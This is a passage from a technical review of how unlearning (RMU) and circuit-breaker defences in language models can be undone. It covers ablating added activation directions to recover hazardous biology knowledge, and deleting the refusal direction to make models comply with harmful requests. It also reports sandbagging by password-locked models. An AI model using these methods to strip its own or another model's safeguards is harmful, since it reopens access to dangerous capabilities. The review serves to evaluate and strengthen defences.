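applied at every layer and every token position. The product **r̂**ᵀ*h* is the activation's component along the direction, so the formula subtracts that component and leaves everything else. Anyone who has the weights can make the change permanent by editing the matrices so that no layer can write along **r̂**.

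A rise in accuracy is good evidence that the knowledge survived. The intervention deletes the same direction for every question, so it can't supply the answers. If the model then gets hundreds more biology questions right, the knowledge must have come from its weights.

In a toy example, suppose the later layers use a signal of length 5, and a defense adds a perpendicular "junk" vector of length 50. The sum has length √(5² + 50²) ≈ 50.2. After the usual rescaling, the signal makes up only 5/50.2, or about 10%, of the length of the vector that the later layers receive. Projecting out the junk direction leaves exactly the original signal, and the later layers can work as before.

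Researchers can only estimate the junk direction, and a small error can leave a lot of junk behind. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true direction, the projection leaves 50 × √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 7 units of junk, which is more than the signal. Partial recovery can therefore come from a slightly wrong direction as well as from lost knowledge. The projection would recover nothing if the defense had replaced the signal with junk instead of adding junk to it. RMU's loss rewards replacement, so the test shows how close training came to replacing the signal.

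### The first test, on Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai ran this test in July 2024, in a few days of work on Zephyr-7B and the RMU version that the method's developers had released. They extracted one junk direction from biology prompts and another from cybersecurity prompts, then projected out both at once.

Projecting out the added direction made the RMU model mostly coherent again. When asked how a feature of ARM processors affects the development of exploits, the RMU model had produced disconnected words, while the ablated model described the feature sensibly. The activations also moved back toward the original model's. But when asked to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain antiviral drug, the ablated model replied fluently that none was known, whereas the original model had named one.

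To measure how much knowledge had returned, they calculated the gap recovered, the share of the lost accuracy that the intervention restores:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy of defended model}}{\text{accuracy of original model} - \text{accuracy of defended model}} .$$

Ablation recovered about 71% of the gap on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on its cybersecurity questions.

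Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works at two levels, which they call "shallow" and "deep" unlearning. At the shallow level, RMU floods the residual stream with junk, an effect that ablation reverses. At the deep level, the model still can't access its knowledge after the junk is gone.

Arditi and Chughtai also proposed an explanation for the deep part. Each neuron in an MLP has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which it writes to the residual stream when it does. RMU's code changes only the output directions, so neurons that fire on hazardous text would keep firing on it but would now write junk. Deleting the junk would not restore anything useful those neurons had previously written. Their preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

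### A different recipe recovers nearly everything

Łucki and colleagues repeated the test on the same Zephyr-7B model, but estimated a separate direction for each layer and wrote their prompts as multiple-choice questions in the style of the benchmark. Biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. They report 54.2% for the earlier method, which removes a single direction at all layers. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, closing about 93% of the gap to the original model's 42.6%. MMLU stayed at 57.3%, so the gains did not come from a general improvement.

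This result is hard to reconcile with the repurposed-neuron account, because a projection only removes part of the activations and could not have restored the old outputs of overwritten neurons. RMU may still have overwritten some neurons, but if so, the loss had no visible effect on biology accuracy. At least for this model and these questions, most of what looked like deep unlearning seems to have been junk that the first recipe failed to remove.

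Recovery also depends on which layers are ablated. Removing the directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers that RMU trained, recovered all of the biology accuracy. RMU left every later layer unchanged, so those layers worked normally once the added directions were gone from their input. Removing the direction at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. One likely reason is that what RMU added at layers 5 and 6 had already disrupted the computation.

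When Łucki and colleagues used the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, biology accuracy reached 53.7% with the model's chat formatting but only 34.1% without it. In some versions of the test, they also had to discard outlier tokens, because Zephyr's activations on the start-of-text marker and the first line breaks are unusual enough to distort the averages. A researcher who tried only the weakest version could have concluded that RMU had removed most of the knowledge.

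Dang and colleagues ran a similar test in their work on random perturbations. Ablation raised their RMU model's biology accuracy from 28.0% to 61.2%, compared with 64.5% for the original model, recovering 91% of the lost accuracy. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 28.6% to 39.8%, compared with 44.3% for the original, a 71% recovery. Adaptive RMU, which scales its target to the length of the original activation, was just as easy to reverse. Dang and colleagues also tested adding noise during unlearning to protect against stray trigger words. This made ablation slightly less effective, but biology accuracy still rose to 58.1%.

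Cybersecurity figures are less reliable than biology figures in all of these studies. Zephyr's cybersecurity gap is only about 15 percentage points, so an error of one point in the accuracy after ablation changes the recovered share of the gap by about seven percentage points.

### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3

The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* extends the test to a second model family and to methods that do not target activations. It covers six unlearned versions, or checkpoints, of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all built to lose the knowledge behind WMDP's biology questions:

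- RMU.
- GradDiff, which makes the model worse at predicting forget-set text while keeping it good at predicting retain-set text.
- NPO (negative preference optimization), a gentler relative of GradDiff that is less likely to wreck the model.
- IDK-AP, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, while preserving its answers to other questions.
- ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, which add a term meant to help RMU and NPO survive later fine-tuning.

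The researcher compared each checkpoint with the original model on forget-set prompts, took the difference in means, and ablated that direction. The original model answered 73.2% of the biology questions correctly. The post also describes a refusal test and a fine-tuning test on the same checkpoints.

| Method | Gap recovered | Accuracy before ablation | Best accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
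| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

For RMU, the calculation is

$$\frac{53.9 - 28.0}{73.2 - 28.0} = \frac{25.9}{45.2} \approx 57\% .$$

Guessing does not distort this ratio, because when a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the guessing compresses all three accuracies in the same proportion.

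As controls, the researcher also ablated random directions and a direction constructed similarly to the real one. Neither produced significant recovery, and MMLU accuracy stayed flat throughout. The gains from ablating the real direction therefore depended on that particular direction, and a general improvement in the model does not explain them.

Projecting out the added direction produced no confirmed recovery for GradDiff or NPO-ILU. The GradDiff model was already badly damaged, with MMLU accuracy of 24.9%, about chance, so it may have had little left to recover. For the four methods that don't target activations, the researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and token averaging and reported the best result, which makes the figures for NPO and IDK-AP somewhat optimistic.

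The low figure for IDK-AP doesn't show that it removes more knowledge than RMU does. RMU trains the model's activations toward a fixed vector, so there is a single direction to find. IDK-AP trains the model to give a particular kind of reply, which may involve changes that no single direction captures.

RMU's 57% on Llama-3 is also lower than the best results on Zephyr, but the Llama-3 test used the earlier method of projecting out a single direction. Projecting out a separate direction for each layer might recover more from Llama-3 as well.

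### Correct letters without correct reasoning

All of these accuracies come from a forced choice. The software takes whichever of the possible answers the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark without being able to explain anything.

The researcher had the RMU and ILU-RMU checkpoints write out their answers to questions whose result changed after ablation, then sorted the answers by hand. For RMU, 40% of the newly correct answers had supporting reasoning, 23% had the right letter but no supporting text, and 37% had an explanation that contradicted the choice or made no sense. For ILU-RMU, 47% had supporting reasoning.

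Counting only the supported answers would lower RMU's 57% to about 23%, but that measure is too strict because the checkpoint also often failed to explain answers it had gotten right all along. It gave supporting reasoning for only 63% of those, and its reasoning for the other 37% was contradictory or incoherent. The original Llama-3 contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. Much of the incoherence is therefore a general problem with the unlearned checkpoint and has little to do with whether the knowledge came back. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are rough.

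NPO is a more extreme case. After ablation, the model's benchmark accuracy more than doubled to 56.4%, but it still produced incoherent text whatever the input. The researcher finds it hard to call this genuine recovery. However, a model with no information about the answers would get only about 25% of the more than 1,200 four-option questions right, so some knowledge must have survived, even though the model could not use it in a sentence.

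These findings have different implications for risk. Forced-choice accuracy is a sensitive measure of leftover knowledge, so it is useful for testing whether a defense erased anything. It is much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could get usable instructions from the ablated model.

### A smaller model, and other ways to find the direction

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, an informal note by duahaulaplanh (2026), reports the same test on Gemma-2-2B. The work comes from an undergraduate thesis and has not had the checks of a published paper. Ablating one direction recovered 74.2% of the biology gap and 65.8% of the cybersecurity gap (the note's own accuracy table gives about 75% and 66%). As a control, ablating random directions perpendicular to that direction recovered nothing.

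The biology and cybersecurity directions were so similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, that duahaulaplanh averaged them into one. Adding this shared direction to the original model, the reverse of projecting it out, also made the model's activations look more like those that precede gibberish, according to a moderately accurate probe. The direction can therefore apparently cause the failure as well as accompany it.

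The cybersecurity result is unreliable, because the original Gemma answered only 34.9% of those questions correctly and the whole gap is about eight points. The biology result is more reliable. Ablation also raised MMLU accuracy from 43.4% to 47.3%, compared with 49.7% for the original model, so the added direction had been lowering accuracy on ordinary questions too.

To see what triggers the junk, duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. In the RMU model, the features that contributed most to the junk direction included infectious diseases and medical imaging. In the original model, the corresponding features concerned syntax and programming. This fits the detector hypothesis well, as RMU appears to use the model's existing knowledge of biology to trigger the disruption.

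Much of this work assumes that the attacker has the original model, which is often true of open models because developers also publish the base version. Releasing only the unlearned version would make the attack harder, but probably not by much. Łucki and colleagues also estimated directions from the unlearned Zephyr alone, by contrasting its activations on hazardous questions with those on Wikitext or MMLU questions. Biology accuracy rose to 52.5% and 54.6% respectively, closing 66% and 72% of the gap with the original model. MMLU accuracy fell by a few points because these contrasts also capture ordinary differences between biology and other subjects.

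*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) took a related approach. It computed the difference between an auxiliary unlearned model and the model before unlearning, then subtracted a scaled version from the activations of the unlearned model under attack. Many of the forgotten facts returned, even when the paper computed the difference on retain-set text. It tuned the strength of the subtraction to maximize recovery, so the result is an upper estimate of what this attack can extract.

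### When the ablation fails

A successful ablation shows that the defense had blocked some knowledge without erasing it, but a failed one shows much less. Research on sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability on a test, demonstrates this directly.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) uses password-locked models, which are fine-tuned to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The ability is certainly still there, since the password brings it back, so these models are a good check on the ablation test.

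Ablation often failed the check. It recovered only 26% of the gap on a password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B and 34% on Llama-3-8B, although it recovered 93% on Qwen3-4B. Le and colleagues then set the component along the direction to the average value it takes when the password is present, instead of deleting it:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - (h^{\top}\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v} + t^{\star}\mathbf{v} .$$

Here **v** is the difference-in-means direction and *t*\* is the value to restore. Ablation is the special case *t*\* = 0. Restoring the right value at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap across eleven password-locked models.

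In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the component was about −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. When Le and colleagues moved it gradually from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Ablation set the component to zero, which is only 29% of the way (28/96), too little to restore accuracy.

The same thing could happen with an unlearning method. If later layers depend on a particular nonzero value along the junk direction, deleting the component removes both the junk and that value. This loss, an error in the estimated direction, or both might limit recovery to 57% or 74% even if all of the knowledge is still in the model. The unrecovered part is only what remains after subtraction. It could be erased knowledge or knowledge that a better intervention would release, so calling it "deep" unlearning suggests more than anyone has shown.

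### The missing test on RR

No one appears to have published an equivalent test on an ordinary model defended with RR. This gap matters because Zou and colleagues observed sharp growth in activation norms, which suggests that RR also adds something large that a projection might remove.

The closest experiment comes from Le and colleagues, who tested a password-locked model with RR training on top. Their method recovered 99% of the gap without RR but −11% with it, meaning the RR-trained model did slightly worse than before the intervention. Other fixed corrections could make the activations resemble those of the unlocked model, but they did not restore the ability. Le and colleagues attribute this to RR rerouting the activations again on every pass through the model, so that later layers undo the correction.

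Removing the LoRA corrections that RR had added restored the ordinary password-locked model. But this would happen with any LoRA training, because the original matrices stay frozen. Removing them also doesn't help an attacker who downloads the model after the developer has merged the corrections into the weights.

The failure is therefore compatible with both suppression and removal. The test may also fail because the vector that RR adds can point in a different direction for each text. Suppose that RR adds a vector of length 50 to each of 100 texts, and that these vectors are all perpendicular to one another. Their average has a cosine of 1/√100 = 0.1 with each of them. Projecting out the average would remove a component of length 5 from each added vector and leave a vector of length 49.7. The test would then find almost no recovery even if RR had left the harmful ability intact.

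A fairer test would need to project out many directions at once. Copying the original model's activations into the RR model, text by text, would be easier, but those activations might already contain the answer, in which case recovering it would prove nothing. Researchers would have to choose the set of directions using one group of harmful prompts and test it on another, with random sets of the same size as a control.

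## How rerouting relates to the refusal direction

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most harmful requests before Zou and colleagues trained it with RR. RR's changes to the activations could therefore act through the model's existing refusal mechanism or through a separate one. The difference affects how to test for surviving abilities. If RR only made the model refuse more firmly, deleting the refusal direction should undo the defense. If RR works separately, the defense would survive that deletion, so the model's continued failure to answer would be weak evidence that RR had removed any abilities.

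### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions (the set *H*) and 128 harmless ones (the set *B*), and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x) .$$

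Like the junk direction in RMU, this is a difference in means, but it is taken between two kinds of text in the same model rather than between two models on the same text. The calculation gives one candidate for each layer and token position examined, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

They then tested whether the direction is necessary for refusal by deleting it while each model answered 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far less often and wrote unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is sufficient, they added it to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused those as well. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

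Deleting the direction barely affected other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU without it and 79.9% with it. However, TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

Ordinary refusal training therefore clearly suppresses harmful computation rather than removing it. Deleting the refusal direction gave the models no harmful examples to learn from, so they must already have been able to write the harmful answers.

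A system prompt can still make a model decline after the refusal direction is deleted. Llama-2's default system prompt is a standing instruction, placed at the start of each conversation, to avoid harmful content. After the deletion, attacks on the 7B version succeeded 79.9% of the time without this prompt and 22.6% of the time with it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model had lost its refusal mechanism but could still follow an instruction to be careful.

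### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so comparing the two kinds of request can't show whether the direction represents harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

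They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the instruction and marks where the model's reply should begin. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to accept had activations like those of other harmful requests. By the end of the template, their activations were more like those of harmless requests that the model accepted. The pattern held for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. These models seem to represent harmfulness first and determine whether to refuse a few tokens later.

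Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. On Llama-2, their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. A rise in refusals could therefore come from a change in either signal.

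To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so judging a request harmful meant giving a word of agreement, the opposite of a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction instead, the model generally kept answering "No". So the harmfulness direction changes whether the model judges a request harmful, while the refusal direction mostly changes how it replies.

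The harmfulness signal is also hard to remove. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. Jailbreaks often leave such signals in place too. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that safety-related signals in the middle layers of two Llama models stayed active even when an attack succeeded. But some prompts that argued persuasively for a harmful request also made it look harmless by Zhao and colleagues' measure.

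### Several directions and many contributing parts

Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Hawasly and Boughorbel computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crimes, of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as a person. Many pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction instead changed the style of the refusal, which could be a moral objection, a statement that the model isn't human or a request for missing details.

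Deleting one safety-related direction from Gemma-2-9B stopped it from refusing any requests for help with crimes, but it still declined 45% of the requests that treated it as a person. One direction may therefore account for most safety refusals but not every way a model declines.

Two versions of Hawasly and Boughorbel's *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* give different results for Llama. In one, after the deletion, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 35% to 64% of the prompts it should refuse, depending on the category, and Hawasly and Boughorbel suggest that redundant paths survived. The other version reports refusals near zero for most safety categories in all three models tested, including Llama. It also warns that the prompts were ones Gemma had refused, so the Llama figures don't compare Llama before and after the deletion.

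An informal replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports the lower figure. Deleting a single direction left almost no refusals. The researcher also deleted each layer's own direction from that layer, and leaving out the most effective layer made no difference. No single layer therefore seems essential to refusal in this model, but this redundancy doesn't protect refusal when the deletion covers all the other layers.

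Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, traced how a model gets from recognizing sensitive content to refusing it. He studied attention heads, the parallel units of each layer's attention mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, a signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, responds to that signal, and later heads strengthen the push toward refusal. Turning off the gate reduced the contribution of five of the six later heads he tested. He found the same order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, but the gate affected a smaller share of the later heads in those models.

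Other heads and the MLPs clearly contribute to refusal alongside the gate. In an initial test on Phi-4-mini, the model refused all 30 sampled requests both before and after Frank turned off its gate. Intervening on 26 heads still left 18 of the 30 refusals in place.

Frank's earlier work also shows that models can detect the same content but respond to it differently. Probes identified politically sensitive prompts with at least 93.8% accuracy in four models, but Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time. A model's existing detector can thus be connected to more than one kind of response, as RR would require if it reused the signal behind refusal.

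Post-training seems to build much of this connection. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction of OLMo-3-7B with the nearest equivalent in the model before post-training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, only about twice a baseline for unrelated directions. Representations of moral content, by contrast, had formed by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them without rebuilding them.

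He then swapped parts of these moral representations between 42 matched pairs of requests to see which parts affected refusal. Swapping a single direction for harm had about as much effect as swapping the wider set, and about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representations. That result may be specific to OLMo-3. In a smaller comparison, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on moral content more broadly, so refusal in the Llama-3 model that Zou and colleagues used may not depend as narrowly on harm.

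### Three possible relations

With harmfulness and refusal separated, RR could relate to the existing mechanism in three ways.

- RR strengthens refusal. Training makes the activations on harmful text point further along the refusal direction, so attacks have more to overcome.
- RR adds a backup with its own trigger. The refusal mechanism stays as it was, and a new one disrupts the model when harmful text gets past it.
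- RR shares the harm signal. The signal that leads to refusal also triggers the disruption, but by a different route.

If RR works by detecting harmful content and corrupting the activations, these possibilities differ in what triggers the detector and what it then does. They could also occur together. The table lists what each predicts, assuming the harmful ability itself survives.

| Measurement on the RR model | RR strengthens refusal | RR has its own trigger | RR shares the harm signal |
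|---|---|---|---|
| Component along the refusal direction on harmful text | Larger | About the same | About the same |
| Typical failed attack | Fluent refusal | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| Reply after deleting the refusal direction | Compliance | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| Reply when the harm signal is absent | Compliance | Gibberish, if the trigger still works | Compliance |
| Effect on a model that rarely refuses | Small | Large | Large |

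RR can add much less protection to refusal if both have the same trigger. Suppose refusal misses 20% of attacks and RR misses 10%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of attacks get past both. If both depend on the same harm signal, an attack that avoids activating that signal gets past both, and as many as 10% could succeed.

### What RR's training data favor

Zou and colleagues designed the training data for Llama-3 to leave refusal unchanged. They put refusals in the retain set and dropped the user's request from some harmful examples. The retain term penalizes any change to the activations on those refusals, including an increase along the refusal direction.

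Dropping the request avoids a conflict between the two sets. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on a request are the same whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. If the same request appeared in both sets, the forget term would push those activations away from their original direction while the retain term pulled them back. Without the request, training can change the activations on the harmful answer without changing how the model responds to the request.

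In tests by Zou and colleagues on Llama-3, adding examples meant to get past refusal lowered the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Keeping refusals in the retain set therefore made the defense slightly weaker, the opposite of what one would expect if RR worked by strengthening refusal. However, leaving them out could also have strengthened the defense by disrupting the model more broadly, which would fit its worse conversation.

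The separation isn't complete. When a harmful example contained both the user's text and an answer, Zou and colleagues applied the forget loss to both, so some training did act on requests. The RR loss also doesn't specify the final direction, so activations on harmful answers could still have moved toward the refusal direction. Zou and colleagues mention deliberately moving them there as future work.

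The results on Mistral-7B-Instruct are harder to explain as strengthened refusal. Zou and colleagues describe this model as having no trained refusal mechanism, and they added no refusals to its retain set. Yet RR lowered its average attack success rate by 87%, nearly as much as the 90% on Llama-3. RR evidently doesn't need a strong refusal mechanism to work, although Mistral declined some harmful requests before RR and may have had a weak one.

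RR's uneven protection across topics is more consistent with RR acting on a harm signal than on a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are much more alike. If RR strengthened a common refusal direction, training on one category should protect against the others almost equally well. On Llama-3 it did not, but this could also happen if RR removed harmful skills topic by topic.

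### When an intervention pushes against refusal

Prefilling bypasses the usual point of refusal because the attacker's opening words come after the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. The original Llama-3 rarely recovered from prefilling, whereas the RR version nearly always resisted it. RR's activations changed sharply while the model was reading the prefilled words, which suggests a mechanism that responds to the answer itself, although a stronger signal at the end of the template could also have carried over into the answer.

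Zou and colleagues also intervened on the activations directly. They took pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, found the main direction in which the activations differed, and added it with the sign and strength that made the model more likely to comply. This raised attack success to 91.2% on the original Llama-3 but to only 8.7% on the RR version. On Mistral the figures were 73.7% and 6.2%. If the defense depended entirely on the original refusal signal, this intervention should have defeated it, so the result favors a second mechanism.

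This test doesn't rule out a stronger refusal signal, because the intervention subtracts a fixed amount from the component along the refusal direction instead of deleting it. Suppose a model refuses when this component is above 5, and the intervention lowers it by 10. A model with a component of 12 drops to 2 and complies. If RR had doubled the component to 24, the same intervention would leave 14, and the model would still refuse. Deleting the component would leave zero in both models and separate the two explanations. Zou and colleagues also calculated their direction differently from Arditi and colleagues, so the two directions may not match.

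The attack success rate can't settle the question either, because a polite refusal and a string of nonsense both count as failed attacks. Zou and colleagues' figures for wrongly refused harmless requests also mix the two, because for RR models they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases or had unusual perplexity. The rise in such refusals on Llama-3 therefore doesn't show that the refusal mechanism became more sensitive.

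The fluency of the replies is more informative. In Assogba and colleagues' tests, three of the four models with circuit breakers mostly answered plain harmful requests with gibberish, and only Llama-3.1-8B stayed fluent. The gibberish is evidence against the idea that RR only strengthens refusal. It is also evidence against RR being a backup that acts only when refusal fails, since a chat model would normally refuse a plain request before writing anything harmful. On those three models, the disruption seems to have replaced refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's fluent replies are compatible with a backup, but they could also be refusals that RR reinforced.

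The evidence suggests that the rerouting mechanism is at least partly separate from refusal. None of these experiments shows what triggers it, because a detector for harmful answers and a connection to the general harm signal would both still work after an intervention aimed at refusal.

### Deleting the refusal direction from unlearned models

A study of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly tested whether refusal was masking their biology knowledge. If it was, deleting the refusal direction should raise accuracy on WMDP. This test is valid only if the direction has been shown to control refusal, so the study first checked each direction on harmful prompts that had not been used to find it.

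Only ILU-RMU passed this check cleanly. Deleting its refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy didn't improve, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 percentage points. By contrast, deleting the direction that unlearning added to the same model raised accuracy by almost 24 points. So in ILU-RMU, the mechanism that blocks biology answers is largely separate from the one that produces refusals.

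This result is weaker evidence about open-ended requests. WMDP has the model answer with one of four letters, and the model may not treat that as a request to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures how closely activations on the WMDP questions align with the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. As its title indicates, it links the letter format to weaker refusal. If refusal was never active on these questions, deleting it could not have raised the score. The result would still show that refusal didn't cause the low accuracy, but refusal might block a written answer to the same question.

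The other five versions didn't allow a fair test:

- In the RMU model, deleting the direction reduced refusals only partly.
- The IDK-AP model complied with most harmful prompts from the start. Its measured refusal rate was 0%, compared with 98% for the original Llama-3, so it had no refusals left to remove.
- GradDiff refused less after the deletion, but it was too badly damaged for the result to mean much.
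- NPO and NPO-ILU wrote text too incoherent to classify as refusal or compliance.

RMU also refused less often than the original model, so unlearning hazardous biology can weaken a model's general safety training. WMDP and MMLU don't measure this side effect. One possible reason for the drop in refusals is that the published RMU recipe uses encyclopedia text as its retain set, so nothing in the loss specifically protects refusals, whereas RR's retain set for Llama-3 includes them.

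Results for ILU-RMU are only indirect evidence about RR. Both methods train on activations, but ILU-RMU targets biology texts, which rarely look like requests that a chat model would refuse. RR targets content that triggers refusal, so it has more opportunity to interact with the refusal mechanism.

### Latent adversarial training, and what no one has measured on RR

Latent adversarial training (LAT), another kind of activation-based training, does reshape refusal. It adds disturbances to a model's internal activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with LAT, and one trained with similar disturbances to its input embeddings, the numbers fed into the first layer.

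LAT made refusal more concentrated, although it had been expected to spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to delete. Across 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the top two directions in the LAT model accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the activations differed, compared with about 54% in the original model and about 49% in the embedding-trained model.

Abbas and colleagues then deleted each model's own refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4%, and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this intervention. But the confidence intervals for the LAT and original models overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%), so the difference may be small or absent. The embedding-trained model's advantage is much clearer. Deleting the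 LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in all three models, which suggests that this direction captured refusal more completely than the other two.

RR might not have the same effect as LAT, because its loss moves activations on harmful answers away from their original values, while LAT trains the model to keep behaving well when its activations are disturbed. But Abbas and colleagues' result for LAT went against what the training method seemed to imply, which is a good reason not to infer RR's effect on refusal from its loss alone.

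No one appears to have published a measurement of the refusal direction in the RR models that Zou and colleagues released. A basic comparison would compute the direction before and after RR and check whether its angle or the size of its component on harmful requests had changed. It would also need to measure how much the direction varies with the choice of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions across post-training methods in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. When it recomputed a direction from resampled prompts, the cosine similarity usually stayed above 0.9, but it fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B. A similarity of 0.75 between the directions before and after RR could therefore reflect a real change in one model and ordinary sampling variation in another.

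A stronger test would delete the refusal direction from an RR model and count refusals, gibberish and competent harmful answers separately. Mostly competent answers would mean that RR depends on refusal, while mostly gibberish would confirm a separate mechanism. Researchers could also test whether RR and refusal share a trigger by adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction to harmless text and seeing whether RR's disruption starts. If it did, the general harm signal would be enough to trigger RR. Otherwise, RR would probably depend on something more specific to harmful answers, which Zhao and colleagues' work on requests has not covered.

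## What probes and lenses can still read

A defense that stops a model from giving an answer may still leave the answer in its activations. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier, on the activations, or by using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer.

The RMU and RepNoise papers both interpret their probe results as signs of removal, but that conclusion has not held up for RMU. The lens finds almost no biology knowledge in the Zephyr-7B model trained with RMU, yet projecting a few directions out of the model's activations restores all of the lost accuracy.

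### How the two methods work

For a question with four options, a linear probe gives each option *k* a score based on the activation *h* at one layer:

$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k^{\top} h + b_k .$$

The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and adjust the weights **w**ₖ and *b*ₖ until the scores match the answers. They then test the probe on other questions. A linear probe can only use information that lies along fixed directions. A probe that is a small neural network can detect more complicated patterns, but it also has more capacity to learn the subject from the training questions.

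The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream after layer *ℓ*, rescales it as the model does before its output, and multiplies it by the output matrix *W*:

$$\text{logits}_{\ell} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell}) .$$

For a multiple-choice question, researchers compare the lens's logits for the tokens A, B, C and D. The lens can't add knowledge, because it isn't trained on the answers. But it can only read information in the output layer's input format, and early layers often use a different one.

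### What each method needs as a control

If C is the correct answer to 30% of the questions, a probe that ignores the activations and always picks C scores 30%, so the baseline is 30% rather than 25%. Small samples also add noise. With half of WMDP's biology questions (about 640), an accuracy near chance has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a score of 28% would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

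A probe can also learn regularities in the questions. For example, if correct options tend to be longer, a probe can pick them out by length, which almost any network's activations will reflect. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network, or on a model whose training data lacked the facts being tested. Only accuracy above the level reached on these control networks is evidence of knowledge in the defended model.

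The test questions also have to cover facts that the probe was not trained on. Activations in a seven-billion-parameter model typically consist of about 4,000 numbers, so a linear probe has about 4,000 adjustable weights per option and can fit almost any labels on 640 examples, including random ones. If the test set contains reworded training questions, the probe may just reproduce the labels it was fitted to on the originals.

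These controls guard against false successes. When a probe fails, the control is instead to show that the same probe works on the original model. The lens needs the same comparison at each layer, since it fails on the early layers of undefended models. Reporting the best layer also inflates the result a little, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be above their average.

### Zero cosine similarity with nothing lost

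RR's forget loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Information from the old activation can still remain, as a small example shows.

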